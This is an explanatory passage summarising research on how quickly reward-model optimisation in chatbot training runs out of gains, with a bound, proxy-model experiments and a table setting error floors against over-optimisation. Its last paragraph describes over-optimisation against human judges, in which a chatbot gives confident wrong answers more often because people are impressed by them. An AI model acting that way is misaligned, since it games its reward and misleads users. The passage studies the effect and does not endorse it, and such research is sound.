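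Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how quickly this happens. They proved that the average gain in true quality from M comparisons is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K is a limit on the divergence from the original chatbot, and p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The bound depends on data because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the system cannot do better than pick the best of those. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 answers is on average at most 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. The figure rises to 4.3 for 10,000 answers and 5.3 for a million. The bound also suggests that K should grow roughly in line with log(pM), because a smaller limit wastes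 information in the comparisons and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded each proxy's highest gold score at any level of optimisation. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results for that proxy show that growth slows sharply but do not establish its exact form. The pattern persisted when the researchers randomly changed about a third of the labels.

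This makes flat learning curves harder to interpret. On an ordinary chart, a curve that grows with √log M soon looks flat, even though the labels are unbiased and more of them would still help a little.

| | Error floor | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Systematic difference between the signal and the target | Any error in the learned reward, including error from too little data |
| When the learner only estimates the signal | Present | Absent |
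| More data of the same kind | Does not remove it | Reduces it if the labels are unbiased |
| Less optimisation | Does not remove it | Reduces it |

With real users, both problems can occur together. A larger dataset will contain more of the confident wrong answers, which will teach the reward model to score them lower if people judge them correctly, but to score them highly with more certainty if people are impressed by them. In the second case, more optimisation will make the chatbot give such answers more often, even with unlimited data. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, so their experiments do not show how large this effect would be.
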